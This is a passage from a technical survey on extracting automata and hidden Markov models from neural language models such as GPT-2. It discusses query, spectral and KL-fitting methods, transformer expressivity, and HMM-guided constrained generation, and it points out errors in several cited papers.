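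The experiments show that the last action predicts the next one fairly well. Averaged over five data sets, the cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the next action) was 2.44 bits for a model that ignores context, 0.93 bits for the automaton, and 0.73 bits for the best model with a longer context. The automaton also helped to predict failure. On records of a coding agent, features based on the automaton's states ranked a failed run above a successful one about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for simple statistics such as length. As a live alarm, the automaton achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

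Cho and colleagues also built one automaton from the customer-service records of four language models and found that it could replay each model's records. They infer that the tools and tasks shape the agents' behaviour more than the model does. But replaying a record only requires that each pair of consecutive actions occurred somewhere in the combined data, no matter how often. The models differed in their transition probabilities, which extraction from a language model is meant to capture. These automata also describe the agent together with its users and tools, and nobody compared them with the language models' own probabilities.

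They argue that the true automaton cannot be recovered in any case, because Gold proved in 1967 that you can't identify a language from positive examples alone. But Gold's theorem is about examples without frequencies. If the records were random samples from a PDFA, Carrasco and Oncina's result would apply, and a state-merging algorithm could find the structure given enough data.

### Data needs and signs of failure

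State merging requires only text, but it needs many strings for each prefix. If two nodes differ by 0.1 in the probability of one symbol, ALERGIA at α = 0.05 needs about 740 strings at each node to keep them separate. For a difference of 0.01, it needs about 74,000. With 20 symbols there are 160,000 prefixes of length four, so even 5 million strings give each prefix at most 31 on average. With 31 strings at each of two nodes, the test counts a difference in a symbol's observed frequency as significant only if it exceeds 0.49. Few next-symbol distributions over 20 symbols differ that much, so most nodes at that depth look compatible.

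Clustering can place a prefix in a state after one visit, because the hidden vector is known, but the text covers too few of the transitions. The transition table of the automaton for news titles has 40 × 20,317 = 812,680 rows, and the original data contain only 205,927 words, so at least 74% of the rows start out empty. Starting the network from cluster centres, as Lecorvé and Motlicek did, fills every row without more text, but a centre is an average and may not resemble any vector that the network produces.

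To check a merged automaton, one can repeat the extraction with twice as many strings. If the number of states stays the same, the sample was probably large enough. If it rises from one or two, that suggests the first sample was too small. If it keeps rising as more strings are added, that suggests either that the merging test is picking up irregularities in the network or that no finite PDFA fits.

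The number of clusters is fixed in advance, so there is no such warning for a clustered automaton. Two useful checks are how much the next-symbol distributions vary within each cluster and how often a symbol leads from one cluster to several others. Each check can miss errors that the other detects. If the clusters in the two-state example follow the last symbol, every symbol leads to a single cluster and the automaton looks deterministic, but the distributions within a cluster vary because it mixes the two parities. If a cluster joins prefixes that have the same next-symbol distribution but different predictions further ahead, the distributions agree, and the mistake can show up only as a symbol that leads to several clusters.

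## Applying query and spectral methods to pretrained transformers

The query and spectral experiments described so far mostly used alphabets of fewer than 100 symbols. OpenAI's 2019 transformer GPT-2 is small by today's standards but has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which form about 2.5 billion strings of length at most 2. A Hankel matrix with a row and a column for each of these strings has about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ entries, and the spectral method needs another matrix of the same size for every token.

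A smaller basis only partly solves the problem. Even the largest basis Eyraud and Ayache used, with 3,000 prefixes and 3,000 suffixes, would require about 450 billion entries for GPT-2's vocabulary. The resulting WFA would also be large, since 100 states would mean 10,000 weights per token, or about 500 million in total, roughly four times the number of parameters in the smallest GPT-2.

The linear algebra could take much less computation. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* considers tables in "tensor train" format, which replaces one huge table with a chain of small arrays, one for each position in the string. With n states and prefixes and suffixes of length l, the number of operations in the spectral step is then proportional to n³ · l times the vocabulary size. For 100 states and l = 2, that is about 10¹¹ operations,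 which is easily feasible. But this assumes that the tables are already in that format, and constructing them in it would require querying the network.

Query learning also scales poorly with vocabulary size. A single query returns the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens, but finding out which state each token leads to from a given state takes one more query per token. Learning a PDFA with 1,000 states would take about 50 million queries before any search for counterexamples.

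### Tokens and text

The same text can correspond to several token sequences. If a, b and ab are all tokens, a model can produce the text ab in one step or two. A five-letter word can be divided in 16 ways, and every division whose pieces are all tokens contributes to the word's probability. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) note in *Transducing Language Models* that the number of such sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

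One method combines the language model with a finite-state transducer, an automaton that reads one string and writes another. To compute the probability that the output begins with a given text, the algorithm looks for input prefixes whose continuations all produce outputs beginning with that text, since the probability of such a prefix covers all its continuations. For a transducer that converts text to lower case, the output begins with ab exactly when the input begins with AB, Ab, aB or ab, so the algorithm only has to add four prefix probabilities.

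For other transducers, the algorithm has to sum several probabilities. If the transducer rewrites bad as ungood, for example, the output begins with ba only when the source begins with ba but not with bad. The sum then consists of the prefix probabilities of ba followed by each symbol other than d, and the probability that the source is exactly ba.

The result is a new language model that supports next-symbol queries over bytes or words. Using bytes could help extraction because there are only 256 possible values. But each query may require several runs of the original model, and the automaton would need extra states to track partly spelled tokens. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use the method to convert models, not to extract automata.

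### Learning from a constrained GPT-2

Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, avoid the large vocabulary by restricting what GPT-2 can generate. They run it alongside an automaton, called the guide, that specifies which symbols are allowed at each step. All other symbols get probability zero, so the learner only has to handle the guide's symbols. A sampling rule, such as keeping only the two most likely symbols, may remove more, and the remaining probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

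Such restrictions can change a distribution greatly. If we keep only the two most likely symbols in each state of the two-state example, q0 emits a with probability 0.625 or b with probability 0.375 and can no longer stop. In q1, b and stop each have probability 0.5, and a is impossible. Every string now contains exactly one a, so the probability of an odd number of a's rises from 0.625 to 1. The restriction can also prevent strings from ending. In an example by Carrasco and colleagues, keeping the top two symbols means strings beginning with b never stop, and the finite strings have a total probability of 0.3.

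Zero probabilities also create unnecessary states. If a guide forbids the symbol a in the two-state example, the constrained model never leaves q0, where b now has probability 0.6 and stop has 0.4. But a query about the impossible prefix a still returns 0.5 for both b and stop, so an ordinary learner adds a second state that no allowed string can reach.

To prevent this, Carrasco and colleagues modify the congruence that defines the states. Two possible prefixes are equivalent if their next-symbol distributions are equivalent after every continuation that is possible for both. Equivalent distributions must also give zero probability to the same symbols. All impossible prefixes form a single separate class. The number of classes is at most one more than under the ordinary congruence, and it can be much smaller.

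The learner Omit-Zero never follows a transition with probability zero. It replaces the equivalence query with random walks through the current automaton and compares the automaton's distributions with GPT-2's. Testing only these strings is enough in principle, because the first disagreement always comes after a prefix that both models can generate.

On random PDFAs with 1,000 states and 10 symbols, Omit-Zero was about 24 times faster than the original algorithm and 3 times faster than a version that recognized impossible queries without sending them to the model. These PDFAs were well suited to Omit-Zero because about 90% of the symbols had probability zero, which left few transitions to follow.

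Sampling rules may still produce extra states. If the second and third most likely symbols are nearly tied, a tiny difference in their probabilities between two prefixes can change which one the rule keeps. The prefixes then allow different symbols and can't share a state, even if GPT-2's original predictions for them were almost identical.

### The case studies

The first case study examined which fields GPT-2 associates with men and with women. The guide allowed ten fields after "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", and the sampling rule kept the top two. When a field's name had several tokens, Carrasco and colleagues multiplied the probabilities along one token sequence and ignored any others that spell the same text. They ran the study with two tokenizer settings, one that puts a space before each word, which makes "medicine" a single token, and one that leaves out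 the space, which splits it into "med", "ic" and "ine".

| Prompt | With spaces | Without spaces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

The tokenizer setting changed the answers more than the person's sex did. The results without spaces probably mean little, since the words run together in GPT-2's input. The figures also overstate the probability GPT-2 assigns to these fields. For example, 0.57 is medicine's share of the top two fields' combined probability, not its probability among all ten. A question this small hardly requires an automaton, since one could compute all 20 probabilities directly.

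The second case study is a better test. Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 generate the digits of numbers between 0 and 1 and compared 10,000 of its samples with samples from a learned PDFA. With the ten digits as symbols and 30 seconds of learning, the two sets of samples did not differ significantly in value (p = 0.49 to 0.86) or length (p = 0.99). The underlying distributions could still differ, because at the usual 5% level the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used detects a difference only if the observed cumulative distributions are more than about 0.019 apart at some point.

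They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits, and ran the algorithm for 300 seconds. The PDFA still matched GPT-2 when they grouped the numbers into ten bins, which mostly checks the first digit (p = 0.76). With 20 bins, or with the numbers and lengths compared directly, the p-values were extremely small, so the algorithm, which had handled ten symbols, apparently could not handle nearly a thousand in that time.

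Learning the automaton and drawing the 10,000 samples took 308 seconds, compared with 400 for Outlines, a program that constrains a language model while it generates. If learning used the full 300 seconds allowed, sampling took about 8, so the time saved would grow with more samples. The samples from Outlines differed from GPT-2's even in the ten-bin test (p = 3 × 10⁻³³). Since Outlines also samples from GPT-2, the two programs presumably applied different constraints.

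### What the constraint hides

Each of these automata describes GPT-2 under a particular guide, sampling rule and tokenizer setting, on a small set of symbols. Rescaling at every step also gives a different distribution from the one GPT-2 would have if we kept only the complete strings that satisfy the constraint. If the symbol *a* is forbidden in the two-state example, rescaling at every step gives the empty string probability 0.4. The original model gives the empty string probability 0.2 and all strings without *a* a total probability of 0.2/0.7, so keeping only those strings gives the empty string probability 0.7. HMM-based methods for constrained generation aim for the distribution over complete strings.

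A constraint can also make a network look better than it is, as da Silva and Yovine (2026) found in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*. They extracted a grammar from a small transformer that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. Their method represents strings as trees and rejects every unbalanced string without querying the network. After 136 queries, it returned exactly the grammar of balanced parentheses.

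They then checked some of the strings that the method had rejected automatically, and the transformer accepted unbalanced strings in 33 of 78 checks. When they let the learner use these answers, it made 13,594 queries and built an automaton with 53 states instead of 2. The transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of the 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings, but the learner chose these strings, so this doesn't estimate the transformer's overall error rate. The original grammar had been perfect because the method assumed the correct answer for all unbalanced strings.

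This work involves no probabilities, and neither does *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024), which uses L\* to extract ordinary automata from transformers that accept or reject strings. Apparently nobody has yet applied query learning or spectral extraction to a pretrained transformer with its full vocabulary.

### Rewriting attention as a recurrence

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a general method for converting transformers to WFAs by rewriting attention as a recurrent network and then applying the spectral method. Their transformer has a single attention layer and no positional information. It computes a query vector q_n from the last token, and a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i from every token. The output is a weighted average of the value vectors, with weights proportional to e^(s_i), where s_i = q_n · k_i.

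One can compute this average one token at a time by storing the average so far, f, and the logarithm of the total weight, g:

g_i = ln(e^(g_{i−1}) + e^(s_i)), f_i = (e^(g_{i−1}) · f_{i−1} + e^(s_i) · v_i) / e^(g_i).

For example, suppose two tokens have scores 0 and ln 3 and values 0 and 4. Their weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so the weighted average is 3. After the first token, g = 0 and f = 0. After the second, g = ln 4 and f = (0 + 3 × 4)/4 = 3, which is the correct average. The published construction then divides by e^g again, which would give 0.75. Omitting that last division corrects the mistake.

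More seriously, every score uses the last token's query. After ab, the scores use b's query. If another a follows, they all have to be recomputed with a's query, but f and g don't contain enough information to do this. A single recurrence therefore can't give the correct output after every prefix.

For this simple transformer, one could run a separate copy of the recurrence for each possible last token and read the output from the copy for the actual last token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that means 50,257 copies. In GPT-2 itself, the query also depends on the token's position and, from the second layer on, on the whole prefix, so no fixed number of copies is enough in general.

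However, the spectral method doesn't need the recurrence, because it can query the transformer directly. The recurrence also doesn't show that a small WFA exists, since it doesn't limit the rank of the Hankel matrix. Finally, the construction uses a single output at the last position, while the probability of a string is a product of predictions at every position.

Agarwal and colleagues use all strings of up to θ symbols as prefixes and suffixes. They state that the WFA is exact on all strings of up to θ symbols if its number of states equals the rank of this table. This is not always true. For example, suppose the only letter is "a" and the strings with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 a's have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0 and 0.125. For θ = 1 the table has rank 1, but the one-state WFA assigns the string "a" a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.25. The error arises because the shifted table includes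 "aaa", whose probability of 0 breaks the pattern of halving. The claim requires the table to have the same rank as the infinite Hankel matrix.

The required computation grows exponentially with θ. For GPT-2 and θ = 2, the table has 6.4 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues say that this obstacle kept them from implementing the method.

### Testing whether the automaton fits

The second half of the paper proposes a four-step test of whether a language model's distribution P is close to a known distribution Q, such as that of an extracted automaton. With high probability, the test should accept if the L1 distance between P and Q is below ε and reject if it is above ε.

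1. Choose a length θ such that Q gives longer strings a total probability below ε/3.
2. Draw samples from P, and reject if more than a share ε/3 of them are longer than θ.
3. Compare the distributions on strings of up to θ symbols with an existing test for finite sets. This test accepts if the distance on these strings is at most ε/3 and rejects if it is at least ε.
4. Return that test's answer.

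The proof that the test accepts good matches contains an error. It assumes a total distance below ε, shows that the long strings contribute at most 2ε/3, and concludes that the short strings contribute less than ε/3. This doesn't follow, because 2ε/3 is only an upper limit and the long strings may contribute nothing. Suppose ε = 0.3, and P and Q differ by 0.2 on short strings and have no long ones. The test should accept, but 0.2 lies between the finite test's two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.3, so the finite test may accept or reject.

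The proof that the test rejects poor matches has a similar gap. If the short strings contribute 0.16 and the long ones 0.19, the total of 0.35 is above 0.3, but the finite test again has no guaranteed outcome. Apart from sampling error in step 2, the steps do support rejection when the distance is above 5ε/3, and acceptance when it is below ε/3 and P also passes the length check. Some gap is unavoidable, since no finite sample can reliably distinguish a distance just below ε from one just above it.

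The formula for θ is also wrong. It uses the logarithm of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the sum of the automaton's transition matrices, but the probability of long strings shrinks like powers of ρ. For a one-state automaton that continues with probability 0.99 and ε = 0.3, the formula gives θ = 1. About 98% of strings are longer than that, but at most 10% should be. θ should be about 230.

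Even with these corrections, the test would be impractical for ordinary text. The required sample size grows almost in proportion to the number of strings of up to θ symbols. If text lengths follow a geometric distribution with a mean of about 500 tokens, θ is about 1,150, and the number of such strings over GPT-2's vocabulary has more than 5,000 digits.

Another problem is that the theorem about the test requires Q to come from an automaton with non-negative weights, but the spectral method often produces negative ones.

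### Distributions that transformers can express

Whether an exact automaton exists depends on the type of transformer. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, show that hard-attention transformers without positional information, used as language models, produce the same distributions as counter-free PDFAs. In hard attention, each head attends only to the position with the highest score. An automaton is counter-free if there is some number k such that, from any state, reading any string k times leads to the same state as reading it k + 1 times.

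The two-state example is not counter-free, because each additional *a* changes the state, so no hard-attention transformer of this kind can represent its distribution exactly. These transformers also can't exactly represent the distribution of the one-letter mixture from the first section, because no PDFA can.

Every hard-attention transformer has an equivalent finite PDFA, so a query learner with exact answers would eventually find it, although it might have an enormous number of states. With softmax attention and unlimited precision, there may be no such PDFA. For example, a head that weights every position equally can compute the fraction of a's so far. If the stop probability depends on that fraction, it can take infinitely many values, but a finite PDFA has only one stop probability per state.

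Transformers with softmax attention and fixed precision can express less than those with hard attention. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that a restricted form of first-order logic can simulate every such transformer. Yang and colleagues show that one of these models, again without positional information, can generate exactly the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on, because the last symbol determines what may come next. A model of the same kind that only accepts or rejects complete strings cannot recognise this set, and neither model can handle repetitions of aab.

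Yang and colleagues also show that a model with one output at the end of the string and a model that predicts each symbol can express different functions. With hard attention, the first kind has only finitely many possible outputs, so it can't represent a distribution that assigns probability 1/2^(n+1) to the string of n a's. This is one reason we can't simply treat the single output in Agarwal and colleagues' construction as a string probability. Yang and colleagues leave models with positional encodings, such as GPT-2, for future work.

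Results in the opposite direction show that transformers can simulate automata. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can compute a WFA's state after every prefix of a string of length T, using a number of layers that grows only as log T. Each position starts with the matrix for its own symbol. The first layer multiplies neighbouring matrices, and each further layer doubles the number of symbols each product covers. Ten doublings are enough for 1,000 symbols. This is consistent with the result about parity, because that result concerns a fixed transformer on strings of every length, while here the number of layers grows with the string.

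The construction requires a wide network. For a WFA with n states, the version with standard softmax attention uses vectors of order n² entries and feed-forward layers of order n⁴ units. With 100 states, that means vectors of about 10,000 entries and layers of about 100 million units, while the smallest GPT-2 has vectors of 768 entries. Rizvi and colleagues also trained transformers to simulate WFAs on synthetic data and found that they can learn compact solutions. But this doesn't imply that a small WFA can imitate a transformer trained on ordinary text.

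## Fitting automata of a fixed size to a large language model

Query learning and spectral extraction infer an automaton's states from the network's outputs, which takes too many queries when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The alternative is to fix the states, or at least their number, in advance and then look for the weights that bring the automaton closest to the language model. Because the size is fixed, this procedure always returns an automaton, even if it matches the model poorly.

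### Why sampled text is enough

The usual criterion is the KL divergence from the language model P to the automaton A, which splits into two sums:

KL(P ‖ A) = Σ_x P(x) · ln P(x) − Σ_x P(x) · ln A(x).

The first sum does not depend on A. The second is the average log-probability that A gives to strings drawn from P. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing this average, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training on text sampled from the model. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) uses this identity to fit a hidden Markov model (HMM) to GPT-2.

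The identity is exact only for infinitely many samples. With few samples, an automaton with many weights also fits random variation in the sample. The samples must also come from the model's full distribution. If the sampler drops improbable tokens, as many do by default, the automaton learns the truncated distribution.

This divergence heavily penalizes an automaton for giving a tiny probability to text the model often produces, but barely penalizes it for giving some probability to nonsense. An automaton too small to match the model will therefore spread its probability widely, and much of what it generates will be text the model would almost never produce.

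### The best weights for a given set of states

Suresh and colleagues start from a "topology", a deterministic automaton with states and arrows but no weights. Let c(q, σ) be the expected number of times per string that the language model produces σ after a prefix that leads to state q. The weights with the smallest KL divergence are then

π(q, σ) = c(q, σ) / Σ_τ c(q, τ), where τ runs over all symbols and stop.

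Suppose the language model is the two-state example. For a topology with a single state, the expected counts are 1.25 for a, 1.1875 for b and 1 for stop. Dividing each count by their total, 3.4375, gives the weights of the best one-state automaton, 0.364, 0.345 and 0.291. If the states record only the last symbol, the counts after an a are 0.344, 0.469 and 0.438, which give weights of 0.275, 0.375 and 0.35. These weights are averages over the two parities, so any automaton with this topology is at least 0.116 nats per string from the example.

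The expected counts can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so Suresh and colleagues estimate them from samples. They use each sampled string only to find which states its prefixes visit, and at each position they add the network's whole next-symbol distribution to the counts. With 1,000 strings from the two-state example, counting the strings that begin with a gives 500, give or take 16, while adding the distributions gives exactly 500.

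A large vocabulary is another problem because each state would need an arrow for every word. The usual solution is to add a failure arrow to a state that encodes less context. The automaton follows this arrow when the current state has no arrow for the next word. Suppose a state has its own arrow only for a, with probability 0.5, and its failure arrow leads to a state where a, b and stop have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The automaton then splits the remaining 0.5 between b and stop in the ratio 0.35 to 0.25, giving them probabilities of 0.292 and 0.208.

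Failure arrows save a lot of space, but they link the weights of different states, so the simple formula no longer applies. The objective becomes a difference of two concave functions. Suresh and colleagues replace the subtracted function with a linear approximation at the current weights, solve the resulting easier problem, and repeat. They can do this separately for each state. The procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best solution.

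### Results with a fixed topology

Suresh and colleagues trained an LSTM on 132 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 words. As a baseline, they built a trigram model from the same text with Katz smoothing and pruned it to 2 million n-grams. They then used 32 million sampled sentences to approximate the LSTM with automata about the size of the pruned trigram model.

| Model | Test perplexity |
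| --- | --- |
| LSTM | 60.5 |
| Trigram model from the training text | 144.4 |
| Trigram model from LSTM samples | 151.8 |
| KL fit, topology from the training text | 140.8 |
| KL fit, topology from LSTM samples | 143.9 |

The KL fit makes better use of the samples than counting. With the topology taken from the training text, 1 million sampled sentences were enough to beat the baseline, whereas a trigram model built directly from samples was worse than the baseline even with 32 million. But the gain over the baseline is only 3.6 points of perplexity, and the automaton remains 0.84 nats per word away from the LSTM on the test text.

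To find out how much of this gap better weights could close, Suresh and colleagues fitted the weights of the same topology to the test text, which gave a perplexity of 121.1. Assuming that the optimization found the best weights, no method can do better with this topology, so at least 0.69 of the 0.84 nats come from the topology. When they built a trigram topology from the test text, with 11 million n-grams, and took the weights from the LSTM, the perplexity fell to 81. That topology is over five times as large as the first and was built from text that would not be available in practice, so 81 is an optimistic figure for trigram automata.

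The method also shrinks existing automata. One automaton spelled out every word in the training text, letter by letter, and had 378,000 transitions after standard minimization. Refitting its weights on a smaller topology that accepts the same words reduced this to 283,000 and raised the cross-entropy only from 1.557 to 1.560 bits per character.

### Distilling a hidden Markov model

An HMM fixes only the number of hidden states, h, and leaves training to determine what each state represents. As before, O_z(x) is an emission probability and T(z, z′) a transition probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are h² transition probabilities, hV emission probabilities and h initial probabilities, so the total is

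h² + hV + h.

For h = 4,096 and GPT-2's V = 50,257, this is 16.8 million + 205.9 million + 4,096, or about 223 million.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues set a maximum length n and pad shorter texts to that length with the stop token, after which only more stop tokens can follow. The HMM then defines a distribution over all texts of up to n tokens.

Training uses expectation-maximization (EM) because the hidden states are not visible. If they were, the expected counts from the previous method would give the best weights in one step. Each round of EM uses the current weights to estimate how often each state emitted each token and followed each other state in the sampled text. It then rescales these expected counts to sum to 1 and uses them as the new weights. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the result depends on the starting weights. If all states start out identical,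 they stay identical.

The forward recursion computes the probability F_t(z) that the text begins with x1 … xt and that the HMM is in state z at position t:

F_t(z) = O_z(x_t) · Σ_z′ F_{t−1}(z′) · T(z′, z).

The two-state example takes five states in this form, because the next state of such an HMM cannot depend on which token the current state emitted. Four states represent the combinations of the last symbol and the parity, and the fifth emits stop. For the string ab, the recursion gives 0.5 to the state "a, odd" after the first symbol and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to "b, odd" after the second. Multiplying by 0.4 for stop gives 0.08, the correct probability.

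### Steering a language model with the HMM

Researchers distil HMMs from large language models mainly to make the models satisfy conditions on a whole text, such as containing certain words. By Bayes' rule, the correct next-token distribution under a condition C is

p(x_t | x_<t, C) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · p(C | x_<t, x_t).

The language model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the finished text will satisfy C, which is a sum over all possible continuations. Nobody can compute this sum for a transformer, so the method uses the HMM's value instead.

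GeLaTo, the system of Zhang, Dang and colleagues, handles conditions that require keywords. Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, introduced as its successor, accepts any condition that a deterministic finite automaton can check. Let s be the state of the checking automaton and δ(s, x) its next state on reading x. The probability B_t(z, s) of ending in an accepting state follows from a recursion that runs backwards from the last position:

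B_t(z, s) = Σ_z′ T(z, z′) · Σ_x O_z′(x) · B_{t+1}(z′, δ(s, x)).

At position n, B is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. These values don't depend on the prefix, so Ctrl-G computes them once per condition. During generation, it only has to average them over the hidden states the HMM might be in. The time for n tokens is proportional to n · m · h², where m is the number of arrows in the checking automaton.

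The finished text is certain to meet the condition even if the HMM is a poor approximation. A token that makes the condition impossible gets probability zero, because the checking automaton can no longer accept. The HMM only affects how naturally the text meets the condition. In an example from the Ctrl-G paper, sentences must end in "in the park". A program that only blocked impossible tokens attached the phrase to an unrelated sentence fragment, while Ctrl-G generated a sentence about a man and a woman walking in the park.

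### Why a poor approximation can be a good guide

The two-state example again stands in for the language model, and the best one-state automaton is the guide. The guide is a poor copy, 0.183 nats per string away from the model. Suppose the string has to end in b. After the prefix a, the language model assigns probability 0.2 to a and 0.4 to b, and stopping is not allowed. Under the guide, the estimated chance of ending in b is 0.345 if the next symbol is a and 0.636 if it is b. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these estimates and rescaling gives a probability of 0.787 for b. The correct value is 0.813, and blocking the stop without a guide gives 0.667.

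The table shows the KL divergence, in nats per string, from the correct conditional distribution to three ways of approximating it.

| Condition | Blocking only | Language model with guide | One-state automaton alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends in b | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.263 |
| Odd number of a's | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.039 |

For the first condition, the guide removes about nine tenths of the error, although the same automaton does worst when it generates the string by itself. As a guide, it only has to estimate roughly how much more likely the string is to end in b if the next symbol is b, and the language model supplies everything else.

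For the second condition, the guide does slightly worse than no guide. The condition concerns parity, which the one-state automaton does not track. After an odd number of a's, the automaton underestimates the chance that the string will still end with an odd number if it continues, so it makes the model stop too early. A guide's usefulness therefore depends on whether it tracks the properties the condition involves, which the overall KL divergence does not measure.

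### Task results

| System | Source model | Hidden states | Sampled texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ctrl-G | TULU2-7B | 32,768 | 5 million |
| TRACE | GPT2-large, Gemma-2B | 4,096 | 10 million |
| Norm-Q | GPT2-large | 4,096 | 200,000 |

The standard test for keyword conditions is CommonGen, which asks for a natural sentence that contains three to five given concepts in any inflection. With GPT2-large as the language model, GeLaTo and Ctrl-G both satisfied every condition. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, Ctrl-G scored 31.5 and GeLaTo scored 29.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a much larger HMM, made practical by a more general algorithm that runs well on GPUs.

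They also applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to test story editing. The system had to continue a story or fill a gap in it while using given phrases, keeping to a given length, or both. People rated the quality without knowing the conditions, and a text counted as a success if it satisfied the conditions and scored above 3 out of 5. Ctrl-G succeeded in 92% of continuations and 79% of insertions, compared with 56% and 24% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4's continuations were rated higher for quality, at 4.40 compared with 4.08 for Ctrl-G's.

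The insertions are the more informative test of the HMM because TULU2 received only the text before the gap, so the HMM alone had to steer it towards the text after the gap. With no other condition, people rated the result 3.77, close to GPT-4's 3.79 and well above the 2.68 of a TULU2 trained specifically for insertion. But every system generated 128 candidates for each example and kept the most probable one. Ctrl-G's candidates were ranked by the language model's probability, which could filter out those that the HMM had steered badly.

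*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a score for a quality such as harmlessness. Each token has a weight between 0 and 1, and a text's score is the product of its tokens' weights. The same backward recursion then computes the expected score of the remaining text. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, GPT2-large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 25.4% of prompts without the method and 2.6% with it. Generation took about 10% longer.

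It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the HMM. The weight of the next token enters the formula directly, so the system would avoid offensive words even without looking ahead, and Weng and colleagues report no run with the token weights alone. They compared two HMMs for Gemma-2B, trained on 1 million and 10 million samples. Average maximum toxicity was 0.359 without control, 0.195 with the first HMM and 0.189 with the second. Ten times as much data therefore accounted for only 0.006 of the total reduction of 0.170, and the perplexity of the generated text rose from 16.8 to 17.7, though they conclude that the quality of the HMM has a significant effect.

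### How much of the HMM the task needs

*Norm-Q* (Gao and Yang, 2025) provides stronger evidence that steering needs little precision. Gao and Yang compressed a 4,096-state HMM distilled from GPT2-large for use with Ctrl-G. More than 80% of its probabilities were below 10⁻⁵. Setting the smallest 85% to zero left the results on a keyword task almost unchanged, but at 86% the success rate fell from 100% to 0%, because some rows of the probability tables were now all zeros and left a state unable to emit any token or move to any state.

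Their solution is to round the probabilities, add a tiny constant such as 10⁻¹² to every entry and rescale each row to sum to 1. With 8 bits per number, the success rate was about 99%, and with 3 bits it was 96.8%. (The abstract describes the 8-bit version as lossless, which is slightly too generous.)

Rounding to 8 bits turned 99.96% of the emission probabilities into zeros, leaving about 82,000 nonzero entries, or 20 tokens per state on average. Each state gives every other token a probability of around 10⁻¹², so each occurrence of such a token adds about 28 nats to the loss. Such an HMM would be a very poor language model, and in Gao and Yang's own curves the HMM's likelihood drops every time they round the weights during training. Yet the rounded HMM steers GPT-2 almost as well as the unrounded HMM does.

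More states did not clearly help either. At full precision, HMMs with 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 states had BLEU scores of 34.4, 35.3 and 34.7. There may have been too little training text. If a sampled sentence has about 25 tokens, the 200,000 sentences contain about 5 million tokens, or one for every 45 parameters of the smallest HMM.

### How faithful the HMMs are by themselves

There is little evidence of how closely these HMMs approximate the language models. The Ctrl-G paper concludes that an HMM's estimate of the chance of satisfying a condition still comes close to the language model's when the model has billions of parameters, but it bases this conclusion on task results. Weng and colleagues judge their HMMs only by the toxicity and fluency of the steered text. Gao and Yang plot the HMM's log-likelihood on sampled sentences held out from training, but give no figure for GPT-2 on the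 same sentences, so readers cannot calculate the gap between the two. Obtaining that figure would have taken almost no extra computation, because the language model computes the probability of every token it samples.

Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*. They distilled an ordinary HMM from GPT2-large and compared its predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". The two distributions were almost identical, although words such as "season" and "game" should be much more likely after the first prompt.

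The remedy, called LTLA, still uses the HMM to predict the continuation but no longer to summarize the prefix. A small added layer takes the transformer's hidden vector as input and outputs a probability for each of the HMM's states. The HMM is the same for every prefix, so the system can still compute the backward values in advance. Compared with an ordinary HMM, LTLA reduces continuation perplexity by about 10% to 15% and next-token perplexity by 60%.

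These figures give a lower bound on the missing gap between the ordinary HMM and GPT2-large. On text sampled from a language model, no other model can have a lower expected perplexity than the language model itself. If Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured perplexity on such text, as their training objective suggests, then the ordinary HMM is at least as far from GPT2-large as from LTLA. A 60% reduction in perplexity corresponds to 0.92 nats for the next token, and a 10% to 15% reduction corresponds to 0.11 to 0.16 nats per token over the continuation, or 3 to 5 nats for 32 tokens. The true gap may be much larger.

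Better fidelity again made little difference to performance on the task. LTLA reduced the toxicity of GPT2-large from 0.254 to 0.015, but TRACE had already reached 0.016 in its strictest setting. The two papers appear to use the same measure, since both give 0.254 for the unsteered model.

The number of states also limits how much information an HMM can carry from the prefix to the continuation, however it is trained. All of this information must pass through the current hidden state, so the prefix and continuation can share at most log₂ h bits. That is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 bits for 32,768. A random ten-digit number contains about 33 bits. If a language model can repeat such a number from earlier in the text, an HMM would need about ten billion states to do the same. Natural text contains many names, figures and topics that return much later, so a large gap between the HMM and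 the language model will probably remain.

### Whether the states explain anything

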